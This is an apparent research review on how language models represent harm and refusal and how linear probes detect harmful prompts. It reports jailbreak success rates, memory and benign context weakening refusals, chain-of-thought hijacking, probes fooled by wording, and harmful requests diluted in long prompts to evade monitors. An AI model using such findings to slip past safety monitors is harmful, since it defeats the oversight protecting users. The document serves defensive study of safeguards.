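Because a probe score doesn't show whether the model uses the information, Li and Harris also changed the computation directly. They switched one later layer on or off while the model read a prompt that the probe had marked as dangerous. In six cases, skipping a layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer, and in one case, running a skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal. In another 170 cases, the model refused either way. Later layers can therefore change whether the model refuses after the probe can detect the harm, but most refusals did not depend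 on any one of the layers tested.

Timing matters more than these single-layer changes suggest. When FlexiDepth ran all its layers only while reading the prompt, its rate of harmful responses on WildJailbreak fell from 41.67% to 9.6%. When it ran them all only while writing the answer, the rate fell to 36.4%. So the decision seems to depend mostly on what happens before the first word of the answer, at least in a model that doesn't reason in writing first. But running all layers only during reading also raised refusals of the harmless but alarming-looking prompts in XSTest from 12.0% to 27.6%. With all layers running throughout, the refusal rate was 7.2%.

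Li and Harris also tried to move a refusal from one prompt to another. In a request for a tutorial teaching developers to find and repair login vulnerabilities, they replaced the last token's activation at layer 16 with the one from a matching harmful request. The model began by saying it was not capable of providing tutorials, but then outlined how developers could make the repairs. A random replacement of the same length did not produce the disclaimer. This is only one example, but it suggests that the last token can carry a tendency to refuse without carrying the whole task. The model could still get the original task from the other tokens.

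### What attention and the MLPs add

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, measured how much attention and the MLPs each contribute to the refusal direction in four open models. Let r be the refusal direction, and let c be the difference in means for one component's output. The component's contribution is

α = (c·r) / (r·r)

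A contribution of 0.2 means that the component supplies a fifth of the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts along r. We can add contributions because every component adds its output to the residual stream.

In all four models, the largest individual contributions came from attention. The MLPs made smaller contributions spread over more layers. The components that Siu and colleagues selected accounted for 50% to 63% of the refusal direction, and many small contributions from other components made up the rest.

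A component can push towards refusal and still add little to the contrast if it pushes about equally on harmful and harmless prompts. Siu and colleagues looked at the two kinds of prompt separately and found that the MLP outputs generally pointed towards refusal to a similar degree on both. Several attention outputs pointed towards refusal on harmful prompts, but on harmless ones their projection onto the refusal direction was near zero or negative. The MLPs thus provide a fairly constant push towards refusal, and attention largely determines whether the total is high enough for the model to refuse. Qwen3-4B was a partial exception, since its MLPs at layers 12 and 14 reduced the contrast.

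A simplified example shows what this could mean for a mixed prompt. Suppose the MLPs always add 3 along the refusal direction, while attention adds 4 for harmful text and −2 for harmless text. The model refuses when the total is above 4. A harmful prompt reaches 7 and a harmless one reaches 1. If attention gives a share λ of its weight to the harmful text, the total is

3 + 4λ − 2(1 − λ) = 1 + 6λ

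The model then refuses only if λ is above 0.5. In this example, benign text takes up attention that would otherwise go to the harmful text, and it also subtracts from the refusal signal. The MLPs add the same amount for every prompt, so they do not help distinguish between prompts. If attention added 0 instead of −2 for harmless text, the total would be 3 + 4λ, and the model would refuse once λ passed 0.25.

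In a real model, the MLPs take attention's output as input, so their contribution would not stay exactly constant. Siu and colleagues also compared wholly harmful prompts with wholly harmless ones, and the attention outputs on a mixed prompt might not fall on a straight line between the two. Still, their results make attention the most likely place for mixing to weaken refusal. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues recovered some of a guard model's lost detections by strengthening attention to the harmful passage.

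### Context that changes the signal

Personalised assistants routinely add benign text to new requests by inserting relevant details saved from earlier conversations. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested five such memory systems with five language models. Harmful responses became more common in all 25 combinations, with relative increases of 15.8% to 243.7%. GPT-4o, for example, gave harmful responses to 14.5% of harmful requests without memories and to between 24.5% and 29.3% with them.

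The prompts contained only three retrieved memories, so the request was far less diluted than one paragraph in a long document would be. Guo and colleagues also added harmless conversations about a single theme, such as money troubles or loneliness, to the user's history. With GPT-4o, harmful responses increased mainly when the request was related to that theme, and stayed about the same or decreased when it was not. The theme should make little difference if benign text weakened refusal only by taking up space. Guo and colleagues conclude that related memories supply an innocent explanation for the request, an effect they call "intent legitimation".

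To see what the memories do inside the model, they examined Qwen3-8B with a memory system that had raised its rate of harmful responses from 8.6% to 22.2%. They plotted activations from clearly harmful and clearly harmless prompts as reference points. Activations from the harmful test requests were close to the harmful reference points without memories, and moved towards the harmless ones when memories were added.

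Ding and colleagues plotted final-layer activations at the last token in three models, using 100 benign requests, 100 openly harmful ones and 100 disguised harmful ones. The activations for the disguised requests had shifted towards the benign side. They shifted back towards the harmful side when the researchers added an instruction to judge whether the request was safe.

They also deleted the words of a prompt one at a time to see which most influenced the output, and compared the 15 most influential words with the original harmful request. With the safety instruction, the overlap rose from 0.16 to 0.33 in Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, and from 0.21 to 0.30 in Llama 3.1. So the instruction appears to make the model rely more on the harmful words, which may explain why Chu and colleagues' safety check worked so well.

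However, an instruction to judge safety also changes what the model is about to write. The model chooses its next word almost directly from the last token's activation in the final layer, so the shift that Ding and colleagues observed could partly reflect preparation for a refusal as well as better recognition of harm. Measuring at the last instruction token in an earlier layer would separate these explanations better.

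Text that the model writes itself can have a similar effect. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that long benign reasoning weakens the refusal component of the activations.

A reminder can reduce the harmful responses that memories cause. Guo and colleagues had the assistant identify memories that might make a request seem legitimate, then told it not to use personal information to justify unsafe requests. With GPT-4o-mini and a memory system called MemOS, harmful responses fell from 28.7% to 19.6%. This is lower than the 23.1% without any memories, so the reminder probably made the model more cautious in general. With another memory system, A-Mem, the reminder also made the assistant worse at using its memories, lowering its score from 29.95 to 24.38.

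### What a two-dimensional plot can show

The evidence that context moves activations comes largely from plots made with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the plotted activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first. The plot uses these two directions as its axes and leaves out the rest of each activation.

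If a straight line separates the harmful points from the harmless ones in such a plot, a linear boundary that uses only those two coordinates also separates them in the full space. Overlap in the plot is much weaker evidence about the full space, because the groups may differ along directions that the plot leaves out. Llorente-Saguer found that the harm direction was about 82 degrees from the direction in which benign prompts varied most. On an axis along that benign direction, a movement of 10 units along the harm direction would appear as only 1.4 units.

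PCA is more likely to capture harm when the data include both harmful and harmless prompts, because the difference between the groups adds to the variation. Guo and colleagues used both kinds of prompt and treated the horizontal axis of their plot as a direction of harmful intent. But the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, so the axis may also reflect differences in topic and style.

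Suppose an activation has one entry for style and another for harm, and a plot's horizontal axis is 0.8 × style + 0.6 × harm. Harmless prompts are near zero on this axis. A harmful request with style 5 and harm 5 is at 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. If conversational memories change its style to 1 and leave its harm at 5, it moves to 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8. The request has moved almost halfway to the harmless group on the plot, even though its harm signal is as strong as before.

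This may not be what happened in Qwen3-8B, where harmful responses did increase. But the plot doesn't show whether memories weakened the recognition of harm, weakened the tendency to refuse, or changed something else that happened to accompany both. A stronger test would measure the components along the harmfulness and refusal directions separately, using pairs of prompts that differ in harm but have the same memories. Researchers could then restore one component at a time to its value without memories. If restoring the harmfulness component brought back refusals, the loss of that component would be a cause of the failure.

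The same test would suit any mixed prompt, and the result would indicate what to fix. If the harmfulness component stayed high while the refusal component fell, the model could be trained to refuse based on the harm it already represents. If both fell, this training would have no harm signal to use.

### Training the two directions to act together

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is an attempt at that kind of training. Chua and colleagues first measured three types of jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B. One lowered the refusal component but left the harmfulness component high. Another did the reverse, and the third lowered both. They also computed new harmfulness and refusal directions from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of the model's replies.

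During the reply, the harm signal returned strongly for two of the three attacks and more weakly for the third, but too late to stop the answer. The model could thus represent its own output as harmful after failing to recognise the request as harmful. Chua and colleagues plotted each type of attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the return look as strong as possible.

HARC therefore trains the model at both the prompt and the reply. For a harmful prompt, let p be the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and let q be the cosine between the activation at the last template token and the refusal direction. The training penalty is

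max(0, m − p) + max(0, m − q)

where m is the level that both cosines should reach. With m = 0.5, for example, a prompt with p = 0.6 and q = 0.1 receives a penalty of 0.4, all of it for the weak refusal signal. For a harmless prompt, the penalty is max(0, p) + max(0, q), which discourages both signals. A matching pair of penalties applies to the reply.

The penalty raises both p and q on harmful prompts and lowers both on harmless ones. Despite the name, nothing in the formula makes q depend on p, so any link between them has to develop during training. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions became much more closely aligned in the trained layers (25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in Qwen-2.5-7B). They recomputed the directions every 200 training steps because training moved them. Two further terms trained the model to refuse harmful prompts explicitly and penalised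 changes to its answers to benign ones.

The table gives the average success rate of four jailbreaks, followed by the share of harmless requests refused on two tests, XSTest and CoCoNot. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same training prompts as HARC. The last row for each model adds DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Model and training | Successful jailbreaks | XSTest refusals | CoCoNot refusals |
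|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unmodified | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC and DPO | 1.5% | 10.0% | 19.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, unmodified | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, HARC and DPO | 26.0% | 5.7% | 9.4% |

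With HARC alone, refusals of harmless requests fell in three of the four comparisons with the unmodified models and rose by 0.7 points in the other. Average scores on five tests of general ability hardly changed. Adding DPO made Llama much more resistant to jailbreaks but raised its refusals on CoCoNot from 8.1% to 19.5%. In Qwen, adding DPO doubled the success rate of jailbreaks compared with HARC alone.

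HARC included a penalty for changing benign answers, which may account for much of the difference in over-refusal between it and ordinary fine-tuning, which had no such penalty. Training at only the prompt or only the reply reduced jailbreaks about as much as training at both. The main benefit of training at both was fewer refusals of harmless requests.

HARC also did little against the jailbreak that lowered both components, reducing its success rate only from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen. Chua and colleagues explain that the method strengthens an existing harm signal and cannot create one. They also found that someone with access to the model's weights could undo the training with about 160 harmful examples.

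Mixed prompts could expose the same weakness. HARC's harmful and harmless training prompts came from separate collections, and the tests did not vary the share of benign text. The method may help when a mixed prompt retains a strong harm signal but fails to trigger refusal, though it is unlikely to help much when benign text has weakened that signal. If HARC works on mixed prompts, it could make the model refuse too often, because it trains the model to refuse whenever it recognises harm anywhere in the prompt. Under the 2025 Model Spec, the model should recognise the harm in the roommate advertisement with a racial exclusion but still write the rest of the advertisement.

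## When probes learn wording instead of harm

Like HARC, many probes rely on training prompts from separate harmful and harmless collections, which differ in much more than harm. A probe may miss a mixed prompt because it has learned to recognise the wording of one collection, and a curved boundary trained on the same prompts could fail in the same way.

### How a probe learns a shortcut

Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer in the training data. AdvBench prompts are blunt demands for something dangerous, while Alpaca prompts ask for things like health tips. A probe trained to distinguish them can classify almost every example correctly by topic, vocabulary or phrasing, and nothing in its training favours harm over these features.

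Suppose an activation has one entry for alarming vocabulary and another for whether the user wants something harmful. Harmful training prompts average (4, 1) and ordinary ones average (0, 0), so the difference in means is (4, 1). A probe that scores prompts by their dot product with this difference gives the average harmful prompt 4 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 17 and the average ordinary prompt 0, and the threshold halfway between them is 8.5. A harmless question full of alarming words, at (4, 0), scores 16, so the probe flags it. A mixed prompt with a harmful request in mild words, at (1, 1), scores only 5, so the probe misses it.

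Now suppose the harmless training prompts use the same alarming words, so that they average (4, 0). The difference in means becomes (0, 1), and with a threshold of 0.5 the probe classifies all four prompts correctly. The training data has changed, but the activations are the same and the boundary is still linear.

### Removing the harm but keeping the sentence

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Their main probe was a support vector machine, which fits the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Its input was the last token's activation at the last layer. Its accuracy was above 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same collections, but it did very badly on new collections of harmful prompts.

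For example, one probe on Llama-3.1-70B was trained on ordinary prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from ForbiddenQuestions. It scored 99.4% on unseen prompts from those two sets and 94.6% on Dolly, another set of ordinary prompts, but only 0.4% on AdvBench. Guessing would give 50%, so something must have led the probe to classify AdvBench prompts as benign. The cause may be grammar, because AdvBench and Alpaca consist mostly of instructions, not questions. The probe may still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones to some extent, but accuracy at a fixed threshold cannot show this.

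Wang and colleagues then ran three studies to find out what the probes had learned. In the first, they replaced the probe with a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only how often words and short phrases occur. It reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the familiar collections, usually above 95%. So wording is enough to separate these collections, though this doesn't prove that the probes rely on it.

In the second study, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with harmless content while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for every cleaned prompt was therefore "benign". The table gives the results for probes trained on AdvBench and one benign collection.

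| Model | Benign training data | Accuracy before cleaning | Accuracy on cleaned AdvBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | Alpaca | 99.0% | 24.4% |
| Gemma-3-4b-it | Dolly | 100.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 99.5% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 100.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Alpaca | 99.5% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Dolly | 100.0% | 29.2% |

An accuracy of 27.5% means the probe still flagged 72.5% of the prompts after they had become harmless. The lowest accuracy was 8.0%, for a Gemma probe trained on Alpaca and JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful prompts.

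The third study looked for the cues the probes relied on. After GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned AdvBench prompts, the accuracy of the probes trained with Alpaca rose to 82.7% on Gemma, 96.0% on Llama and 99.8% on Qwen. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned typical phrasings of instructions and certain trigger words.

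The recovery after rephrasing is weaker evidence than it seems, because every rephrased prompt was benign. A probe that labeled all unfamiliar phrasing benign would also have scored well, and the AdvBench result on Llama-3.1-70B suggests that some probes did something like this. Rephrasing the original harmful prompts too would have shown whether the probes could still detect harm. The results on cleaned prompts are stronger evidence, although some of those prompts were in slightly odd English.

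Changing the type of classifier did not solve the problem. On Gemma's activations, logistic regression and a neural network with 100 hidden units both scored 99.0% before cleaning and about 23% to 30% afterwards. But when Wang and colleagues asked the language models directly whether prompts were safe, they answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly. This suggests that the models contain information about harm that the probes miss. The evidence would be stronger if it came from the cleaned prompts, since wording alone separates the original collections.

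### Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) made 450 pairs of requests, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic and in a similar form. For each of five models, he built a linear probe from the difference in means between 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. The probes separated other AdvBench prompts from safe XSTest prompts with an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999. On his main set of 70 pairs, the AUROC was only 0.701 to 0.860.

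At thresholds chosen in advance, the probes caught 94.3% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 68.6% to 98.6% of the legitimate ones. The harmful request still scored higher than the legitimate one in 83% to 93% of pairs. The probes had therefore learned something related to harm, but scores varied so much from pair to pair that no single threshold worked well. Even after thresholds were refitted on some of the pairs, the average of the two error rates (harmful requests missed and legitimate requests flagged) was 23% to 33% on the remaining pairs.

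The same probes flagged at most 1.2% of the safe XSTest prompts, while the probes of Wang and colleagues flagged 40% to 80%. The two studies used different layers and tokens and set their thresholds differently. Evidently a low false positive rate on XSTest does not guarantee a low rate on other legitimate requests about dangerous subjects.

### Asking the model to classify the prompt

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tried to make linear probes generalise better by following the user's message with a short instruction to begin the response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe read the activation at the last token of this instruction. The system then removed the instruction from the model's stored state, so it had no effect on the answer the user received.

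They used 13 collections of prompts, nine of which contained malicious examples, and always tested a probe on a collection left out of its training. The instruction improved AUROC in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and malicious collection. The table shows the average changes in AUROC, multiplied by 100, and in recall at a false positive rate of 1%. In the control condition, the model had to choose between the meaningless labels A and B.

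| Model | AUROC, malicious or benign | AUROC, A or B | Recall, malicious or benign | Recall, A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.8 | +3.6 | +19.6 | −8.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.6 | +1.2 | +4.5 | +4.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B | +3.2 | +2.7 | +24.2 | +17.6 |

The meaningless labels improved AUROC about as much as the meaningful ones, so most of the gain came from the instruction to classify rather than the words "malicious" and "benign". The meaningful labels did help recall on Llama and Gemma. An off-topic sentence in place of the instruction made almost no difference to AUROC on Llama or Qwen but raised it by 1.3 points on Gemma.

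These gains are useful but fairly small. Fomin had earlier found that AUROC was 8 to 16 points lower when classifiers were tested on an unfamiliar collection, so an improvement of under four points probably closes only part of the gap. The probes were also still trained on malicious prompts and ordinary chat. They may have generalised better because they detected harm more accurately, or because the instruction made the same superficial cues more consistent across collections. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect true harmfulness. Testing the probes on the cleaned prompts would help to show which explanation is correct.

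The method might also help with mixed prompts. Ding and colleagues found that an instruction to judge safety made models rely more on the harmful words in a prompt, which should counteract dilution. David and Fomin did not vary the share of benign text, so their results don't show whether this happens.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

The same kind of shortcut can also cause the opposite error, over-refusal. XSTest tests for it by pairing safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used these prompts to train linear probes on four base models. The probes had clearly learned more than vocabulary, since they reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931 on types of prompt that were absent from training, while the best text-only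 classifier reached 0.728.

The probes did much worse on OR-Bench, a larger collection of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. Their AUROC was 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, they flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful prompts and 29% to 42% of the harmless ones, but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Training on contrasting pairs therefore helped mainly with prompts built the same way.

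*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* looks at where such prompts lie in activation space. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B harmless tasks with alarming content, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. They counted every refusal of these mixed prompts as an over-refusal, though Chu and colleagues would consider some of those refusals correct.

In the middle layers, the activations clustered mainly by task. The silhouette score for tasks peaked at 0.45, while the score for refused and answered prompts within a task peaked at 0.17. Over-refused translation requests were close to answered translation requests, not to the openly harmful requests that the model refused. The direction from answered to over-refused prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the ordinary refusal direction.

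Because the two directions overlap only partly, ablating the ordinary refusal direction is a poor way to reduce over-refusal. It reduced over-refusals from 55% to 25% but cut refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20%. Steering the activations differently for each task eliminated over-refusals on the test prompts, but refusals of harmful requests still fell to 30%.

The main analysis included only 48 over-refusals, 28 from translation and 20 from sentiment analysis, so it provides little evidence about how the geometry varies across tasks. A probe could distinguish over-refusals from refusals of harmful requests almost perfectly at the first layer. Maskey and colleagues warn that this may reflect differences in wording, because the two groups came from different collections.

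If translation requests occupy a different region from direct requests, a threshold fitted to direct requests may be wrong for translations. A linear detector could still learn to correct for this if it were trained on harmful and harmless content within each task, since linear probes identified the task with 99% accuracy by layer 6. For example, if translation lowers every score by 3, the detector can add 3 when the task is translation. This correction works only if the task shifts the scores of harmful and harmless content by about the same amount.

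### Training on closely matched examples

Matched examples can also improve the language model's own refusals. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. One version trained only on refusals refused 84.75% of the manipulative requests, up from 9.47%. But it also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%, even though its training covered only politics.

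They then had a language model rewrite harmful requests as benign requests on nearby topics, and added about 5,000 of these to the training data. For the benign requests, training penalised departures from the original model's behaviour. They tested the result on 1,539 separate pairs, each with a harmful and a benign version of the same request:

| Training data | Benign requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
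|---|---|---|
| Without benign counterparts | 32.94% | 91.88% |
| With benign counterparts | 4.16% | 87.72% |

The additional data prevented about 443 unnecessary refusals in the test set, but also about 64 correct ones. This is a net improvement if the two errors are equally serious, but it may not be if missing a harmful request is much worse. The experiment covered only one topic, and the same method produced the training and test pairs. López-Ávila and colleagues measured the model's answers and not its activations, so the additional data may have changed how the model represents the requests or only how it responds to them.

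### What better data can repair

Schwarz has the best evidence that matched data can fix a linear probe. He trained new classifiers on three of the models, using labelled pairs instead of AdvBench and Alpaca. On held-out pairs, these classifiers, including logistic regression, reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995. Classifiers trained on the 70 main pairs also reached 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs. The activations therefore already contained the distinction between harmful and legitimate requests, and a linear classifier could use it once the training data required it.

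However, classifiers that saw only the words of the 70 pairs reached about 0.95 when they too were trained on matched examples. The language models that drafted the pairs may have left verbal cues that distinguish the harmful versions. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found signs of a similar problem in spam detection. Adding a few generated examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, apparently because the probes overfitted to the generated style. Matched data can replace one shortcut with another, so a probe also needs testing on pairs from a different source.

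For mixed prompts, a suitable training set would place harmful passages in long documents, at different positions and in different proportions. Each document would be paired with a copy in which only the harmful passage had been made harmless. The two versions would share the same length, task and surrounding text, so the probe could not use these to tell them apart. Training on these pairs could correct poorly chosen weights and a threshold that is wrong for long inputs.

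Better data would help less if benign text weakened the harm signal. In the earlier two-entry example, suppose more benign text moved the mixed prompt from (1, 1) to (1, 0.2). A probe that had learned the right direction would still miss it at a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch it, but would work only if random variation in harmless prompts rarely exceeded 0.1. The convexity result also means that better data cannot help a linear probe if the model only averages parts that must each pass on their own.

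Some of the relevant facts may not be in the prompt. Schwarz gives the example of malware analysis, which may be legitimate during an authorised investigation and harmful without permission. If two users send the same text and only one has permission, the model computes the same activations for both. No probe can distinguish the two requests, whatever its training data or the shape of its boundary, so the operator would have to verify permission separately.

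## Combining token scores across a long prompt

A probe with well-chosen weights can still miss harmful content in a mixed prompt. The weights score each token's activation separately, so the detector also needs a pooling rule to combine the scores into one result. This rule determines how much a short harmful passage counts, and changing it can change which errors the probe makes even if the boundary for each token stays the same.

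### Five pooling rules

Let s₁ to s_N be the linear scores of the N tokens in a prompt. Mean pooling gives every token the same weight:

mean = (s₁ + … + s_N) / N

Attention-weighted pooling uses a second set of learned weights to give each token a logit eᵢ, and averages the scores in proportion to exp(eᵢ):

attention = (exp(e₁)·s₁ + … + exp(e_N)·s_N) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(e_N))

The maximum keeps only the highest score:

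maximum = max(s₁, …, s_N)

The other two rules start from windows. Let mₜ be the average score of the w tokens ending at token t. Rolling-window pooling takes the highest window average, and top-K pooling takes the mean of the K highest:

rolling window = max over t of mₜ  
top-K = mean of the K largest mₜ

For example, suppose the 12 tokens of a mixed prompt have these scores, with a harmful passage in the middle:

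−2, −2, −2, −2, 3, 4, 3, 2, −2, −2, −2, −2

In a benign prompt of the same length, every token scores −2 except one alarming word, which scores 5. The table uses windows of four tokens, K = 3, and attention logits of 2 for tokens with positive scores and 0 for the rest.

| Pooling rule | Mixed prompt | Mixed prompt plus 100 benign tokens | Benign prompt with one alarming word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.33 | −1.82 | −1.42 |
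| Attention | 1.93 | −0.93 | 0.81 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Rolling window | 3 | 3 | −0.25 |
| Top-K windows | 2.25 | 2.25 | −0.25 |

With a threshold of zero, the mean misses the mixed prompt at both lengths. Attention catches the short version but misses the long one and flags the benign prompt. The maximum catches the harmful passage however long the prompt is, but gives the benign prompt an even higher score. The two window rules classify all three prompts correctly because the harmful passage lasts for several tokens, while the alarming word in the benign prompt does not.

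### A maximum is not linear

Taking the maximum of linear token scores produces a nonlinear detector of the whole prompt. Suppose one two-token prompt has scores (4, −2) and another has (−2, 4). Averaging their activations token by token gives scores of (1, 1), because each token score is linear. The maximum score is 4 for each original prompt and 1 for the average, so a detector with a threshold of 2 flags both prompts but not their average. No linear detector can do this, because if two points are on the harmful side of a linear boundary, their average is too.

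Mean pooling is linear in the activations of a prompt of fixed length, so the claim that linear probes must fail on diluted prompts applies to it. The claim does not apply to every detector that scores tokens linearly, such as one that takes the maximum token score. That detector still misses harmful prompts in which no single token's score crosses the threshold. It can detect harm that arises from combining parts of the prompt only if the model has already combined those parts in some token's activation.

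### Short texts do not settle the choice

McKenzie and colleagues compared mean, maximum, attention, rolling-window and last-token pooling with a rule they call softmax pooling, which works like attention but uses each token's score, divided by 5, as its logit. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best on their test conversations, while last-token pooling did consistently badly. The maximum and a 40-token rolling window came close to the best methods only on a set of medical dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on context from all its tokens, which a maximum discards.

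They also found that the probe can put most of its attention on the wrong tokens. In one example, it gave a high score to the word that made the request dangerous but attended mostly to harmless words about research, so the overall score was low. Placing a high-stakes request after an ordinary one could also lower the score. These examples were written by hand, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

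*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports nearly the opposite ranking on texts of at most 512 tokens. Reading the last token gave a mean AUROC of 0.952 over 20 domains, compared with 0.885 for the maximum token score and 0.853 for the mean token score. The two studies used different tasks and training methods, so the disagreement may reflect how much of the relevant information each model had accumulated by the end of the text.

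The maximum looks better when the evidence is local and the text is longer. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested pooling rules for detecting false statements in long answers. In Mistral-Nemo, raising the answer limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens increased the maximum's lead over the mean from 8.1 to 12.1 AUROC points. But these answers were still about a thousand times shorter than the longest prompts some services accept, and AUROC does not measure how well a threshold chosen on shorter texts works on longer ones.

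### Harmful requests among a million tokens of code

Kramár and colleagues tested that case on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using probes on activations from a middle layer to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The main training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all short prompts. The long benign test prompts contained an ordinary coding question and several code repositories, and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The long attacks had a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The researchers discarded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because the same requests appeared in the training data.

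The table shows the two kinds of error on these long prompts. All the probes except the two linear ones passed each token's activation through a small MLP before pooling.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Trained with attention, tested with a maximum | 0.0% | 43.97% |
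| Trained and tested with a maximum | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling-window attention | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The first two rows are the most informative about linearity. Both probes learned their linear weights the same way, with mean pooling on short prompts. At test time, the second probe instead took the highest value of a moving average that gives half its weight to the newest token, and misses fell from 99.13% to 1.73%. The linear scores must therefore have contained a usable signal near the harmful request, which the mean had diluted with scores from the code.

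The second probe also raised many more false alarms. A moving average that gives half its weight to the newest token depends mostly on the last few tokens, so it behaves much like a maximum. In the toy example, it peaks at 2.6 on the mixed prompt and at 1.5 on the benign one.

Rolling-window attention mostly avoided both errors. It takes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and uses the highest one, so distant code cannot dilute the request and a single odd token has less influence. Its error rates were similar to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash itself prompted as a classifier, which missed 6.06% of the long attacks and flagged 0.7% of the long benign prompts.

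These comparisons are imprecise because some of the miss rates appear to rest on only a few missed attacks. The rates for the probes trained without long prompts all fit a test set of 231 attacks, which would make 3.03% seven misses and 1.73% four. The differences between the mean or ordinary attention and the window rules are far too large to be due to chance, but those among the best probes could be. The window probe also missed 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation.

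### Why averages lose the harmful passage

The averaging model explains why the mean fails. Suppose a million-token prompt contains 100 harmful tokens, and each benign token scores −2. The harmful tokens would need an average score above 19,998 to bring the mean above zero.

Lowering the threshold for long prompts would help only up to a certain length. If the harmful tokens score +6, they raise the mean of a 10,000-token prompt by 0.08. If benign scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 2, random variation shifts that mean by only about 0.02, so the harmful passage is detectable. In a million-token prompt, the harmful tokens raise the mean by 0.0008, while random variation shifts it by about 0.002. Differences in topic and programming language would add more variation, so no threshold on the mean could reliably detect the passage.

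Attention can resist dilution if it gives harmful tokens much higher logits, but the gap must grow with the logarithm of the prompt's length. For 100 harmful tokens to receive a quarter of the total weight, their logits must exceed those of the benign tokens by 3.5 in a 10,000-token prompt and by 8.1 in a million-token prompt. Training on short prompts does little to push a probe toward a gap of 8.1, because a smaller gap is enough to classify those prompts correctly.

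This fits the results for Gemini. Kramár and colleagues describe the attention probe as prone to false alarms on long prompts, but in their main results it flagged none of the long benign prompts and missed 87.88% of the long attacks. When they added long prompts to the training data, it missed only 1.34%. So attention pooling can work at this length, but the probe has to learn the larger gap. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, because their activations did not fit in the accelerators' memory and the researchers had to keep moving data in and out.

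Attention can be made to adapt to length without such training. Gollapudi and colleagues tested one method in a language model's own attention layers, multiplying the logits by a constant times ln N so that the gap grows with the length of the input. Another method replaces softmax with α-entmax, which can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that, if all the relevant tokens share one logit and all the others share a lower one, a fixed gap can give the irrelevant tokens zero weight at any length. For a common setting (α = 1.5) and 100 relevant tokens, a gap of 0.2 is enough. Either method might help a probe, but the more completely a pooling rule ignores ordinary tokens, the more it behaves like a maximum.

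### Why a maximum raises false alarms

A maximum gives every benign token a chance to set off an alarm. Let q be the probability that a benign token scores above the threshold. If the tokens are independent, the probability that the detector flags a benign prompt of N tokens is

1 − (1 − q)^N

With one false alarm per million tokens, the chance of being flagged is 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt, 1% for a 10,000-token prompt, and 63% for a million-token prompt. The calculation is the same as for checking a document in pieces, with each token as a piece.

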